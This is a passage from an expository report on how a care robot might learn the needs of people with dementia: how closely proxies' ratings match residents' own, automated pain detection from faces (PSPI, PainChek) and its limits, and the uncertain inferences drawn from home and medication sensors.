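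The formula also discards the therapist's knowledge quickly. If a situation came up in every round, his starting estimate would carry only about 1% of the weight by the sixth. That is reasonable in a game where every move is plainly right or wrong, but it would work badly for what a daughter has learned about her mother over forty years, because a few odd days during an infection would outweigh it.

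### How closely proxies match the person

Researchers test proxies by asking the person and the proxy the same questions separately. One measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the two answers always match and about 0 if answers about the same person are no closer than answers about different people.

Higashi, Hays and colleagues (2005), in *Do proxies reflect patients' health concerns about urinary incontinence and gait problems?*, interviewed 43 patients aged 75 or over and the people whom the patients named as knowing most about their health. Patients' and proxies' answers correlated at 0.63 for physical health, 0.52 for concern about incontinence and 0.29 for confidence about not falling. None of these patients had impaired cognition. The researchers asked the proxies how worried they themselves were about the patient, rather than how worried they thought the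 patient was, so the 0.29 partly reflects differences in how much the two people worry. Excluding just one pair, a patient and fiancé whose answers differed greatly, raises it to 0.40.

Hutchinson, Khadka and colleagues (2024), in *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses*, asked 63 care-home residents in South Australia to rate their own quality of life. They asked a relative of each resident for two ratings, one giving the relative's own opinion and one answering as the resident would. Forty-one of the residents had mild-to-moderate cognitive impairment, and the study excluded people with severe impairment. On a scale where 0 is as bad as being dead and 1 is full quality of life, residents rated their own lives at 0.77 on average. Relatives' ratings averaged 0.67 when they gave their own opinion and 0.64 when they tried to answer as the resident. Agreement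 within individual pairs was slightly better when relatives tried to answer as the resident.

The table shows agreement on four of the topics for the 41 residents with impairment. The measure is weighted kappa, which gives some credit for near misses. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Topic | Relative's own opinion | Relative answering as the resident |
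|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Emotional well-being | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Pain management | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Activities | 0.07 | 0.00 |

With so few pairs, these figures are rough. The true value for pain could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.4.

*Can care staff accurately assess health-related quality of life* (Parker, Petrou and colleagues, 2017) used a much larger sample, comparing the answers of 556 residents of English care homes with those of staff. Only 23% of the residents had a recorded diagnosis of dementia, but 71% scored as cognitively impaired on a test. The average ratings were close, at 0.56 from residents and 0.51 from staff on a similar scale, but they differed more within subgroups. Staff rated residents without depressive symptoms 0.13 lower than the residents rated themselves, and those with severe symptoms 0.22 higher. They also overrated the health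 of residents in considerable pain.

### Private matters

Many researchers expect agreement to fall as questions move from what others can see to what only the person can feel. The high figure for mobility and the low figure for pain fit this pattern. The figure for activities does not, because relatives and staff can see whether someone joins in the singing. However, they may not know whether she has enough to do that she enjoys.

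The individual questions in the study by Higashi and colleagues are a better test, because incontinence is such a private subject. Patients and proxies agreed rather well on worry about reaching the toilet in time (a correlation of 0.64) and on lost sleep (0.63). They agreed less on worry about smelling of urine (0.39) and hardly at all on having to watch how much to drink (0.07). But the correlation was also just 0.08 for difficulty with dressing or bathing, which anyone in the house can observe. Agreement seems to depend less on how embarrassing a problem is than on whether it disturbs the other person too. A husband knows that his wife hurries to the toilet at night, but he may never notice that she has stopped drinking tea after six, and a robot that offers drinks would need that information.

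This comparison used only about two dozen pairs, and the researchers had already dropped the questions they judged too dependent on inner experience for a proxy to answer. Agreement on those questions would probably have been worse.

### Everyday preferences

A robot needs to know a person's preferences about baths, music and company more often than their overall quality of life. The Preferences for Everyday Living Inventory measures how important such things are to a person. *Do Family Proxies Get It Right?* compared 85 nursing-home residents' answers on 72 preferences with the answers their relatives gave for them. The averages differed clearly on only 12 preferences, but exact agreement between each resident and their relative was poor. Agreement improved when the researchers reduced the answers to "important" or "not important", which is often all a robot needs to know. Relatives underrated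 how much residents cared about activities for personal growth, and this gap was linked to residents' hearing loss.

It would be unfair to expect a proxy's answers to match a resident's perfectly, because residents' own answers vary. In *Preference consistency*, nursing-home residents gave exactly the same answer five to seven days later 66% of the time, and military veterans did so 56% of the time. A proxy can still do somewhat better than these figures. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer on 80% of occasions. Two of her own answers will match about two-thirds of the time, while a daughter who always gives the usual answer will match her 80% of the time.

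Staff may underestimate how important residents' preferences are to them in general. *Comparing Resident, Proxy, and Staff Respondents for Nursing Home Residents’ Preferences* (Kunicki, Madrigal and colleagues, 2022) examined assessments of 16,111 US veterans who had entered nursing facilities after treatment for heart failure. Staff were less likely than residents to rate each preference as important, while family proxies rated some important more often than residents did and others less often. However, the staff and residents were answering about different veterans. Staff answered for only 2% of the veterans, who were presumably among the sickest and may have cared less about some of the activities.

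### One treatment choice in three

The most studied question is whether relatives can predict which medical treatments a person would want. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 articles and found a median accuracy of 71%, with about half the studies between 64% and 75%. Several studies asked people to imagine having dementia rather than asking people who had it.

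*Advance Care Planning in Dementia* did ask people with early dementia, 60 of them, along with their carers. For tube feeding in the person's current state of health, it reports agreement of 20%, "no better than chance". What chance would produce depends on how common each answer is. If a share *p* of people want a treatment and carers predict it for a share *q*, carers who guessed blindly would still agree with them at a rate of

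chance = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

and kappa measures how much of the remaining room for improvement they achieve:

κ = (observed agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

In this study 98% of people wanted antibiotics in their current health, and carers predicted that 95% would. Random guessing at those rates gives 93% agreement, so a carer could be right that often without knowing anything about the individual. For tube feeding, 65% wanted it and carers predicted that 51% would, which gives 50% agreement by chance. The study reports 20% agreement and a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of −0.02. On a yes-or-no question, 20% agreement would be much worse than chance, with a kappa of about −0.6. The reported kappa implies that chance agreement was about 20%, as it would be on a scale with five equally common answers. The agreement figure presumably counts only exact matches on a finer scale, where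 a carer who had the right general idea could still be marked wrong.

The same arithmetic applies to the 71% agreement between relatives and patients. If half of all patients want a treatment and relatives predict a yes half the time, 71% agreement gives a kappa of 0.42, which is usefully better than chance. If both shares are 80%, kappa is only 0.09, and a robot would be right more often if it assumed that everyone wants the treatment than if it asked relatives. Percentage agreement shows how often a robot would act correctly on a relative's word, but kappa is needed to tell whether asking the relative added anything.

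Relatives seem to predict a patient's wishes better when the two have discussed them beforehand, though the evidence is mixed. Clayton and colleagues' review includes a 1998 study by Sulmasy of 300 pairs, in which the odds of a correct prediction were 1.9 times as high when the patient had discussed end-of-life care in detail with the relative. It also includes Moorman's 2008 study of 2,750 pairs, which found that discussion reduced relatives' uncertainty but not how often they were wrong. A robot should therefore not rely heavily on a relative's confidence as a sign of accuracy.

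### Scatter and bias

A proxy's errors may scatter in both directions or lean in one. Averaging several answers reduces the scatter, but does nothing about a lean that the proxies share. If *n* proxies have the same bias *b* and independent scatter with standard deviation *s*, the expected squared error of their average is

b² + s²/n

and asking more people soon stops helping.

Bias in proxy ratings is hard to correct because it varies from person to person. On a falls scale that runs from 10 to 40, the proxies whom Higashi and colleagues interviewed were on average 3.0 points more worried than the patients. The average difference between a patient and their proxy, in either direction, was 6.2 points. Software that adjusted every proxy's score by three points would leave at least half of that difference. In the English care homes, the direction of the bias changed with the resident's mood.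 Adding 0.05 to every staff rating would correct the overall average but make the ratings of severely depressed residents less accurate.

One source of bias is *projection*, in which people assume that someone else wants what they would want. The relatives in the Australian study gave similar answers for themselves and for the resident. This fits projection, but they may have thought that the resident agreed with them. Sulmasy also found that relatives with experience of life-sustaining treatment were less accurate, perhaps because they were remembering how they had felt about it. A set-up interview could check for projection by asking "What would you want?" before "What would she want?" and recording how often the answers differ.

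Hutchinson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a carer's anxiety or depression also affected agreement, though they could not test this themselves. Carers can have memory problems too. *Mild cognitive dysfunction of caregivers* gave a short cognitive test to 550 pairs of patients and carers, and in 12.3% of the pairs the carer made more errors than the patient. The patients had an average age of 59 and were not selected for dementia, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens when an 85-year-old looks after her husband.

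Carers also have interests of their own. A care worker with ten residents may prefer them quiet and seated, and a daughter may prefer safety to the walk her father wants. *From Micro to Macro* (Abbott and Williams, 2020) describes research with 27 care workers on how pervasive risk avoidance affects care based on residents' preferences. A subtler bias appears in *Rating the importance of nursing home residents' quality of life* (2005), where respondents without cognitive impairment considered quality of life less important for residents with cognitive impairment. A proxy who thinks this way may say "she doesn't mind" because the proxy doesn't think it matters much. Such biases are the most dangerous for a robot to follow, because following them makes the carer's day easier and nobody complains.

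### When the proxy may be right

All these studies treat the person's own answer as the standard, but disagreement alone doesn't show whose answer is wrong. In the English data, residents with worse cognition reported better health. Parker and colleagues suggest that some may have had trouble with the questions and answered "no problems" by default. The Australian residents' answers deserve more trust, because only five of the 63 scored below 17 out of 30 on a cognitive test, and Hutchinson and colleagues cite research in which people scoring at least 17 could answer their questionnaire reliably.

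Physical tests can sometimes help show whose answers are more accurate when residents and staff disagree. The English researchers measured residents' walking speed, balance and ability to rise from a chair. Residents who did better were less likely to report problems with washing and dressing, while staff answers about these problems showed no such link. This favours the residents' answers, but the analysis had already adjusted for a separate staff rating of daily activities, which may have reflected much of what staff knew. The finding that staff overlook depression has a similar weakness, because the residents supplied both the depression scores and the health ratings, and people who describe themselves gloomily on one form will tend to do so on another.

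If a woman says she is content and her son says she is miserable, there is no independent way to check who is right. He may be noticing something she has forgotten by the time anyone asks, or he may be grieving for the person she was. She may also have adapted to her condition when he has not. His report gives the robot good reason to look for other signs of distress, but not to replace her answer with his.

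### Combining several proxies

A robot can start with what similar people like, then adjust for each answer from family or staff. *Activity Preferences Among Older People With Dementia Residing in Nursing Homes* (Park and Kim, 2022) found that 71% of the women in its Korean sample preferred physical or social activities to quieter ones such as television and puzzles. Carers answered for residents who couldn't, so this figure also contains some error from their answers.

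Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.71 that a new resident prefers the group walk to television. Her daughter, who is right 80% of the time on such questions, says her mother prefers television. A care worker, who is right 65% of the time, says she prefers the walk. (Both accuracy figures are invented.) The prior odds are about 2.4 to 1 in favour of the walk. The daughter's answer divides them by 0.8/0.2, which lowers the probability to 0.38. The care worker's answer then multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, which raises the probability to 0.53. This is too close to even to choose between the two activities, so the robot should offer her both.

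This calculation assumes that the proxies make their mistakes independently. If the care worker had read "likes walks" in a file that the daughter's brother filled in, a second answer from the brother would add nothing. Each proxy's accuracy also varies by subject, so the robot needs separate figures for, say, the daughter on music and the night staff on sleep. It can estimate them from questions the woman answers herself on her better days. Block and Roberts found that many residents start answering for themselves again after a proxy has answered for them.

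With three proxies and no correct answers at all, the pattern of agreement still contains some information. Assume that proxy *i* is right with probability pᵢ whichever answer is true, and that errors are independent. If proxies *i* and *j* agree at a rate of aᵢⱼ, then

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

The agreement rates between three pairs of people give three equations, which can be solved for how often each person is right. If the daughter agrees with the son 62% of the time and with the care worker 56%, and the son and care worker agree 54% of the time, then the daughter is right 80% of the time, the son 70% and the care worker 60%. In practice the method needs far more questions than anyone would answer. After 100 questions, a true agreement rate of 54% could easily be measured as 49% or 59%, which is enough to ruin the estimate. If the son and daughter have discussed the matter, their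 shared mistakes will also make both look more reliable than they are.

Proxies often disagree. In *Interrater Agreement Between Resident‐Self Assessments and Proxy Rated Assessments*, agreement between relatives and care-home staff was generally even lower than agreement between relatives and residents. *Discordance in ratings of symptoms experienced by nursing home residents* found only fair agreement between relatives and staff (a kappa of 0.26), with relatives reporting a heavier burden of symptoms. A robot that raised an alert at every disagreement would do so constantly, so it makes more sense for it to learn the usual gap between two proxies and flag an unusually large one, or any conflict over something with serious consequences, such as whether a resident chokes on thin liquids.

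The robot should record conflicting answers separately, with the name of the person who gave each one and the date, instead of averaging them. If a daughter says that her mother bathes in the morning and the staff say in the evening, the average might be two in the afternoon, which is wrong according to both. Both answers may also be right, for example if the daughter visits on Sundays and her mother bathes early that day out of a habit of getting ready for church.

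## Reading pain and distress from face, voice and behaviour

When a woman starts shouting at three in the morning and can't explain why, her daughter is asleep in another town and the care worker on duty may have met her only last week. A robot in her room has little information except her face, voice and behaviour.

### Behaviour as a sign of an unmet need

The nursing researcher Donna Algase and her colleagues proposed that carers should regard shouting, hitting out or refusing to be washed as understandable expressions of a need, rather than dismiss them as symptoms of dementia. In their need-driven model, as *Taking Another Look* describes it, such behaviour comes from fairly stable features of the person combined with triggers in the surroundings. In Jiska Cohen-Mansfield's unmet-needs model, which *Digital biomarkers for early agitation detection in dementia* applies to agitation, dementia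 weakens a person's ability both to tell others about a need and to meet it without help. For example, a thirsty man who cannot ask for water or find the kitchen may pace and call out.

Some care workers already treat shouting as a sign that something is wrong. *Agitation near the end of life with dementia* quotes one as saying, "The person will not shout for just no reason." Such staff looked for pain, thirst, constipation, boredom, fear, noise or a missed family visit. A robot would have difficulty identifying the cause, because the same shout could fit almost any of these.

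A rival theory, the progressively lowered stress threshold model, puts more weight on the surroundings. As *Environmental Triggers of Specific Subtypes of Agitation in People With Dementia* summarises it, people become agitated when the demands on them exceed what they can tolerate, and their tolerance falls over the day. A woman who shouts at five in the afternoon may only want quiet. A robot could allow for both theories by turning the television down before offering her a drink.

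Christine Kovach and colleagues tested a related idea with 78 people who had moderate to severe dementia. Staff planned each person's activities to balance stimulation and calm. *Current evidence of randomized clinical trials on hospice-eligible patients with agitation* reports that average scores on an agitation scale fell from 39.0 to 30.5 with the planned activities, and from 32.6 to 32.3 without them. But the treated group started 6.4 points higher and ended only 1.8 points lower, and unusually high scores tend to fall even without treatment.

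Kovach also developed the serial trial intervention, in which staff work step by step through possible causes of a behaviour, including pain, and try remedies. *The implementation of the serial trial intervention for pain and challenging behaviour*, the protocol for a Dutch trial, reports that the American version reduced discomfort and behavioural symptoms. *Effectiveness of treatments for people living with severe dementia* describes two trials in which pain management lowered observed pain scores, though estimates of the person's pain did not improve in one of them.

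Checking for pain early is sensible. *Towards person-centered pain management in dementia* cites Australian records in which specialists identified pain in 65.6% of referrals for behavioural symptoms. Asking people about their pain may not reveal it. *Pain Assessment in Nursing Home Residents Living with Dementia* (Resnick, McPherson and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of pain in 13% of 156 nursing-home residents with dementia from verbal reports, and in 27% from observation.

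### From video to alert

Most automated pain detection works from the face, and much of it builds on the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. The system breaks any expression into 44 *action units*, each produced by one muscle or a small group of muscles, and a coder grades the strength of most of them from 0 to 5. In *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior*, Prkachin and Hammal (2021) estimate that training takes about 100 hours and that coding takes about 100 minutes for each minute of video, so manual coding is impractical on a ward.

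Only a few of these movements go reliably with pain. The Prkachin and Solomon Pain Index (PSPI) combines them:

PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

AU4 is a lowered brow, AU6 raised cheeks, AU7 tightened eyelids, AU9 a wrinkled nose and AU10 a raised upper lip. AU43 is 1 if the eyes are closed and 0 if they are open, and the index runs from 0 to 16. Raising the cheeks and tightening the eyelids use the same muscle around the eye, so taking the larger score avoids counting one movement twice. Someone with a brow score of 3, cheeks at 2, eyelids at 4, upper lip at 1 and closed eyes would score 3 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 9.

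*Problems of video-based pain detection in patients with dementia* (Kunz, Seuss and colleagues, 2017) describes how software can detect pain from video. The software looks for a face in each frame and skips the frame if it finds none. Otherwise, it rotates and scales the face to a standard view. It then estimates the strength of each action unit from the wrinkles and the positions of points such as the corners of the mouth, and uses a set of rules to decide whether the pattern indicates pain. Because the rules use action units, the system can show a nurse which facial movements led to its decision. Other systems estimate a pain score directly from the image, which is more accurate according to *SynPAIN* (Taati, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025), but harder to explain.

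Someone has to choose the threshold at which a score triggers an alert. Some researchers have counted any PSPI above 0 as pain, but a sleeping person who is not in pain scores 1 for closed eyes. Even a sensible threshold can produce many false alarms. One of the earliest systems that Prkachin and Hammal review detected 82% of the frames that showed pain and wrongly flagged 30% of the others. About half of its alerts would be false if 27% of frames showed pain, and seven out of eight would be false if only 5% did.

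A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more pain. Requiring the expression to last for several seconds also reduces them, but by less than it would if the thirty frames in each second were independent readings, because a shadow that looks like a frown in one frame will still be there in the next.

### What the software learns from

Prkachin and Hammal cite a count in which about 41% of the studies in this field used the same collection of videos, which shows 25 people with shoulder pain moving their arms. Human coders had given every frame a PSPI score, and the software learned to reproduce those scores. It therefore learned how the coders rated a face, which is only indirect evidence of what the person feels.

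This limits what any test against the coders can show. Suppose the coders correctly judge whether someone is in pain 80% of the time. A program that copied all their mistakes would agree with them 100% of the time and so score higher than a perfect pain detector, which would agree with them only 80% of the time.

In *Using observational facial descriptors to infer pain in persons*, Lautenbacher, Walz and Kunz (2018) showed 32 nurses and 30 people from other occupations short videos of older people, half of whom had dementia, receiving harmless or painful pressure. Descriptions such as "opened mouth" and "narrowing eyes" clearly separated the painful pressure from the harmless one. But the descriptions explained only 9% of the variation in how much pain the people in the videos reported, and the nurses did no better than the other viewers. The figure is low partly because everyone in that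 analysis had received the same painful pressure, so their reports had less room to differ. Still, facial expression seems to be a better guide to whether someone is in pain than to how severe the pain is.

In 2021 Rezaei and colleagues published a video model that learned from the shoulder-pain collection and from new recordings of older people, many with severe dementia. It compared each frame with a reference frame of the same person, so that permanent wrinkles would not count as a frown. Its area under the curve, the probability that it scores a random frame with pain higher than a random frame without pain, was 0.86 for people with dementia and 0.85 for those without. Guessing would produce 0.5. The similar results for the two groups are encouraging, but the correct answers again came from human coding of the face.

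Taati and colleagues later tested the same model on artificial faces. They used an image generator to make 5,355 pairs of pictures, each with a neutral face and the same face either in pain or doing something else, such as laughing. The area under the curve fell to 0.729 for young faces and 0.663 for old ones, and to 0.623 for older East Asian faces. A generated face is labelled as in pain only because the prompt asked for it, so odd images may account for part of the fall. The gap between young and old is harder to explain this way, since both sets came from the same generator. Adding the older artificial faces to the training data improved average precision on real recordings of older adults by 2.4 percentage points. At the time of the paper, the model was also being evaluated in four nursing homes in Saskatchewan.

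### PainChek in use

PainChek, an Australian app for phones and tablets, is already in routine use. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor* draws on 2,125,022 PainChek assessments of 89,230 nursing-home residents between 2018 and 2023. The app scans the face for three seconds and gives one point for each of nine facial movements it detects. A trained person then completes a checklist of 33 other signs, covering the voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body. A total score of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 mild pain, 12 to 15 moderate pain and 16 or more severe pain.

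Without the checklist, a robot running the app could never produce a result above "mild", because the face contributes at most nine points. To replace the human observer, the robot would have to recognise a groan, a protective way of moving and a change in someone's sleep. Prkachin and Hammal say research on detecting pain from voice and body movement is only just beginning.

Atee, Hoti and colleagues (2022), in *Faces of Pain in Dementia*, analysed 22,194 assessments of 3,144 people. Tightened eyelids were the most common facial sign in severe pain, but they appeared in only 48.6% of severe-pain assessments. The study had no separate measure of pain. Facial signs count towards the score that defines severe pain, so some connection between the two is built in.

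The developers chose PainChek's cut-offs to match the Abbey Pain Scale, on which an observer grades six kinds of sign from 0 to 3. The main American study also compared PainChek with this scale. It covered 103 residents of five nursing homes who had moderate to severe dementia and could not reliably report pain. Two people assessed each resident at the same time, one with PainChek and one with the Abbey scale, without seeing each other's results. The figures below come from PainChek's help page *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices* and a 2025 conference abstract by Mak, Burack and colleagues, *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*.

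| Pain level | PainChek agreed when Abbey gave this level | Abbey agreed when PainChek gave this level | PainChek gave the same level on a retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 75.5% | 82% |
| Mild | 69.1% | 89% | 56% |
| Moderate | 75% | 82.8% | 53% |
| Severe | 83.3% | 38.3% | 25% |

The result for mild pain missed the study's target. The results for moderate and severe pain met their targets, but under an easier rule that ignored the margin of error, and the figures for severe pain come from very few cases. When PainChek's result was "no pain", the Abbey observer recorded some pain about a quarter of the time, which matters if a robot does nothing after that result.

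The Abbey scale gave inconsistent scores when repeated, with a test-retest correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.73 for PainChek. If none of that inconsistency came from real changes in pain, even a perfect measure would correlate with a single Abbey score at only about 0.77 (√0.59). Brett and Severn note that British guidelines recommend two other scales for people with severe cognitive impairment, but not the Abbey scale.

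One of those two is PAINAD, which rates breathing, vocal sounds, facial expression, body language and how easily the person can be consoled. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025) compared it with PainChek among 63 people with dementia in two London hospitals. At rest, PainChek ratings indicated pain 14% of the time, while PAINAD indicated it in 40% of patients and the Abbey scale in 43%. PainChek and PAINAD scores correlated at 0.53 at rest and 0.79 after movement. PainChek may have missed a lot of pain, or the other scales may have counted other discomfort as pain, and the study had no independent way to tell which.

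The better match after movement suggests that a robot should check for pain after a person moves. Someone with a painful hip may be comfortable in a chair but wince on standing up. PainChek quotes the American study's lead investigator recommending assessment after movement as well as at rest. A robot that helps people stand or turn in bed would be well placed to do this.

In October 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) allowed the PainChek Adult app to be sold as a prescription device. Only trained health professionals may use it, and only to assess nursing-home residents who have moderate to severe dementia and do not speak. They must interpret the score alongside other clinical information. A robot that used the score to make its own decisions in a private home would fall well outside these terms.

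### Where face reading fails

In *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain* (2022), Lautenbacher, Hassan and colleagues compared the commercial program FaceReader 7 with human coders on 400 clips of healthy adults during painful heat. The program detected only about a third of the facial movements (action units) the coders found. It detected 63% of lowered brows but just 36% of tightened eyelids, one of the most prominent signs of pain. The action units it reported were less often correct for the older group, whose average age was only 52.

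These were favourable conditions. The researchers selected 40 people from an original 126, excluding nine because of the video quality or camera angle, 17 because glasses or hair covered part of the face, and 44 because their faces did not respond consistently to the pain. A robot can't exclude such people, and it will often see a face from the side, against a window or half under a blanket. It could move closer for a better view, but approaching someone's face may well add to their distress.

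Taati and colleagues found that a newer version of FaceReader failed to find a face in 6.8% of their images of older people, compared with 1.2% for younger people. It failed on 12.4% of faces in pain, compared with 1.2% of neutral ones, and on 29.9% of Black faces in pain. Recording these failures as "no pain" would therefore hide pain that the robot is meant to detect. If one face in ten is in pain and the rest are neutral, the overall rates imply that more than half of the failures would be on faces in pain. In a real home, turned heads and bad light would cause many more failures and make each one a weaker sign of pain, but the robot should still record them as "could not read the face".

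A grimace deserves attention, but a still face, even on a good camera, is poor evidence that a person is not in pain. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face, a stroke can paralyse one side of it, and Kunz and colleagues warn that psychotropic drugs, which many people with dementia take, can make subtle expressions harder to detect. The American PainChek study excluded anyone who could not fully or partly produce facial expressions. Prkachin and Hammal add that a substantial share of people in pain studies show no sign of pain in their behaviour.

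Other feelings can also look like pain. Atee and colleagues point out that a lowered brow occurs in sadness too, and that raised cheeks are part of a smile. One system that Prkachin and Hammal describe distinguished pain from a neutral face and six other emotions with 84.5% accuracy, but people had posed those emotions for the camera. People who are really frightened or disgusted move their faces differently from actors. Kunz and colleagues recommend training software on examples of real distress without pain, though they consider it unethical to provoke such distress in people with dementia. Measuring heart rate or sweating does not solve the problem, because fear changes both.

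### From pain to a wish for relief

Even a correct pain score shows only that the person probably has a need. It doesn't identify the cause, and it reveals even less about what the person would like done. A woman whose hip hurts may want a cushion or a painkiller, or she may want to be left alone. She may prefer some pain to the drowsiness that a painkiller brings, or want to finish her walk first. A robot that treats her grimace as a request for medicine is guessing at her preference, because the same grimace is consistent with all of these wishes.

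The choice of remedy matters because treatment can do harm. Resnick, Galik and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Implementation of the PAIN-CPG-EIT*, warn that both untreated and overtreated pain can impair sleep and daily functioning and increase behavioural symptoms. A robot can safely tell a carer what it saw and when, or offer the cushion and notice whether she pushes it away, which may reveal more about what she wants than scanning her face again.

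### Learning one person's signals

A simple way to adjust pain detection to a person is to compare their face with their own neutral expression. Kunz and colleagues designed a system that learns this expression over time, because people with dementia often can't produce one on request. But if the person is in constant pain while the system is learning, it may treat a pained face as neutral and then detect only pain that is worse than usual. A carer who knows the person should check the reference images, and the robot should collect new ones after successful pain treatment.

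Some researchers have fitted models to individuals. Prkachin and Hammal describe one that first estimated the PSPI from video, then used the person's earlier pain ratings to learn how strongly that person's face expressed pain. This approach could suit someone in early dementia who can still rate her pain but may later lose the ability. It can't help someone who has never been able to give a rating.

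Many people with profound intellectual disabilities cannot report their needs. They may use neither speech nor pictures, and their signals can be unlike anyone else's. One woman might hum when she is uncomfortable, while another hums when she is happy, so a general model of humming would not work for either of them. The European INSENSION project set out to build a system for this group that would interpret each person's facial expressions, gestures and sounds. Such a system needs carers to explain what the signals mean, and it needs a record of what happened after someone acted on them.

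Suppose, using invented figures, that a robot records whether a woman hums in each quarter-hour of the day. She hummed in 12 of the 15 quarter-hours just before carers turned her and she settled, and in 10 of 60 others. Humming is therefore 4.8 times as common when she needs turning. If she needs turning in 10% of quarter-hours, hearing her hum raises the probability that she needs it to 35%. This probability is high enough to justify asking a carer to check her position, but too low for the robot to assume it knows what is wrong.

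With only 15 examples, the true rate of humming before a turn could be anywhere from about half to 95%. The connection may also look stronger in the record than it is. Carers who believe humming means discomfort will turn her when she hums, and she may settle because somebody has come, or because the discomfort was about to pass anyway. Turns made on a fixed schedule, whether or not she is humming, would be a fairer test. If she settles just as often after those turns, the hum may mean something else.

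## Sensors, routines and the robot's own record

Sensors in the home can record much of what a robot needs to know, such as whether a man slept, went out or opened the fridge, so the robot need not ask him. The equipment is mostly simple. *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Early Cognitive Decline* lists a typical set: contact sensors on the medication box and doors, infrared motion detectors, pressure sensors in the bed, an activity wristband, and tags on keys and wallets. None of these records video. The motion detectors register only whether something moved, and the researchers have to infer people's activities from combinations of such signals.

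A robot with a camera can also keep a log of what it saw, though this takes away some privacy. If a woman asks where her glasses are, the robot can tell her that it saw them on the hall table at ten o'clock. The answer should include the time, because someone may have moved them since.

### From an opened drawer to a swallowed pill

Sensors detect physical changes, but the robot usually needs to know something that those changes only suggest. Suppose a man keeps his pills in a kitchen drawer, and a contact sensor registers that the drawer opened at 8:05. Before the robot can conclude that he has taken his morning pill, it has to accept four claims.

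| Claim | Possible evidence | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The drawer opened | Contact sensor | The sensor has come loose |
| He opened it | Motion in the kitchen, nobody else at home | His wife came back for the scissors |
| He took out this morning's pill | Broken circuit on a blister pack, or a lighter bottle | He pushed out the wrong day's pill |
| He swallowed it | Sensor inside the pill, or a camera | He put it down and forgot it |

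Mason, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Technologies for Medication Adherence Monitoring and Technology Assessment Criteria*, reviewed devices for the last two steps and found that most rely on indirect signs. An electronic bottle records when the cap comes off, so it miscounts if someone opens it out of curiosity or takes out several doses at once to carry around. A blister pack with a printed circuit registers each dose separately, but pushing out one pill sometimes breaks the circuit around its neighbours. One dispenser releases the pill straight into the person's mouth but still can't confirm that they swallow it.

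A sensor inside a capsule can confirm that someone has swallowed it. Stomach fluid activates the sensor, which sends a signal to a patch on the abdomen. In experiments, such sensors detected between 95% and 99.1% of swallowed pills. But the patch irritates some people's skin, and a man with dementia may forget what it is for and peel it off. Video could also confirm swallowing, but *A computational framework for longitudinal medication adherence prediction in breast cancer survivors* (2025) calls it too intrusive for everyday use and explicitly assumes that opening the bottle means taking the pill. This assumption is presumably safer for most cancer survivors than for someone who may open the bottle and forget why.

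The same assumption affects figures about dementia. *An Ecologically Valid, Longitudinal, and Unbiased Assessment of Treatment Efficacy* reports 77% compliance, measured with an electronic pillbox, and such boxes generally record when they are opened. The share of pills that people swallowed could have been lower, or it could have been higher if they sometimes took out two days' pills at once.

The uncertainty grows with each step, because the probabilities multiply. To use invented figures, there might be a 95% chance that the man himself opened the drawer, a 90% chance that he then took out the right pill, and a 95% chance that he swallowed it. The chance that all three happened is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 81%. All three figures may be lower on a morning when he is confused. A log entry of "pill taken" leaves out this uncertainty, so it is better for the robot to store "drawer opened,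 8:05" and work out the rest when it needs to. If his wife later mentions that she opened the drawer to look for the scissors, the software can revise its conclusion.

Reminder systems produce similarly ambiguous records. For *Remindful*, Lai and Mihailidis (2026) put tablets in the homes of two men with dementia. The tablets displayed reminders, which the men could answer with "Done", "Do Later" or "Not Done". The log for the first home shows responses to 120 of 144 reminders over four weeks, and the log for the second shows responses to 252 of 979 over eight weeks. The second man sometimes did a task after the reminder had disappeared from the screen, and appointments often kept him and his wife away from home. She also occasionally corrected the log after seeing him finish something. A doctor therefore could not tell from these totals alone whether he was coping worse than the first man.

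The first man's better figures were unreliable too. He found the buttons hard to press accurately, other people in the house acted on his reminders, and he sometimes pressed "Done" without doing the task. Two households are too few to show how common such errors are, but they show that a log can overcount or undercount the tasks a person completes.

### Learning the usual day

Some needs can't be recognized from a single event. A woman who is falling ill may sleep badly, stay in bed and go to the bathroom more often, but each of these changes means little by itself. Software can learn what her days are usually like and flag the ones that differ.

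Software can model a routine as a *Markov chain*, in which the probability of each step depends only on the step before. *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* (2026) describes a system that modelled people's days this way and checked them for activities at unusual times or frequencies. In the simplest version, the software counts how often the person goes from each room to each of the others and turns the counts into probabilities. It needs separate counts for day and night, because going from the bedroom to the front door is ordinary at 9 a.m. but worrying at 3 a.m.

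The *entropy rate* of the chain measures how unpredictable the person's movements are:

H = −Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability of going from room *i* to room *j*, and πᵢ is the share of all moves that start in room *i*. If a woman leaves the kitchen for the living room 90% of the time and for the hall 10% of the time, the inner sum for the kitchen is 0.47 bits. If she is equally likely to go to either room, it is 1 bit. Someone who moves between rooms without a pattern has a high entropy rate.

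Mou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Smart Home Monitoring for Delirium-Relevant Anomaly Detection*, used this measure as a stand-in for disorientation. They searched recordings from 13 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment for signs of delirium, a sudden confused state that an infection can cause. Their software compared each day's movement, sleep, agitation, vital signs and possible urinary infections with the same person's previous ten days.

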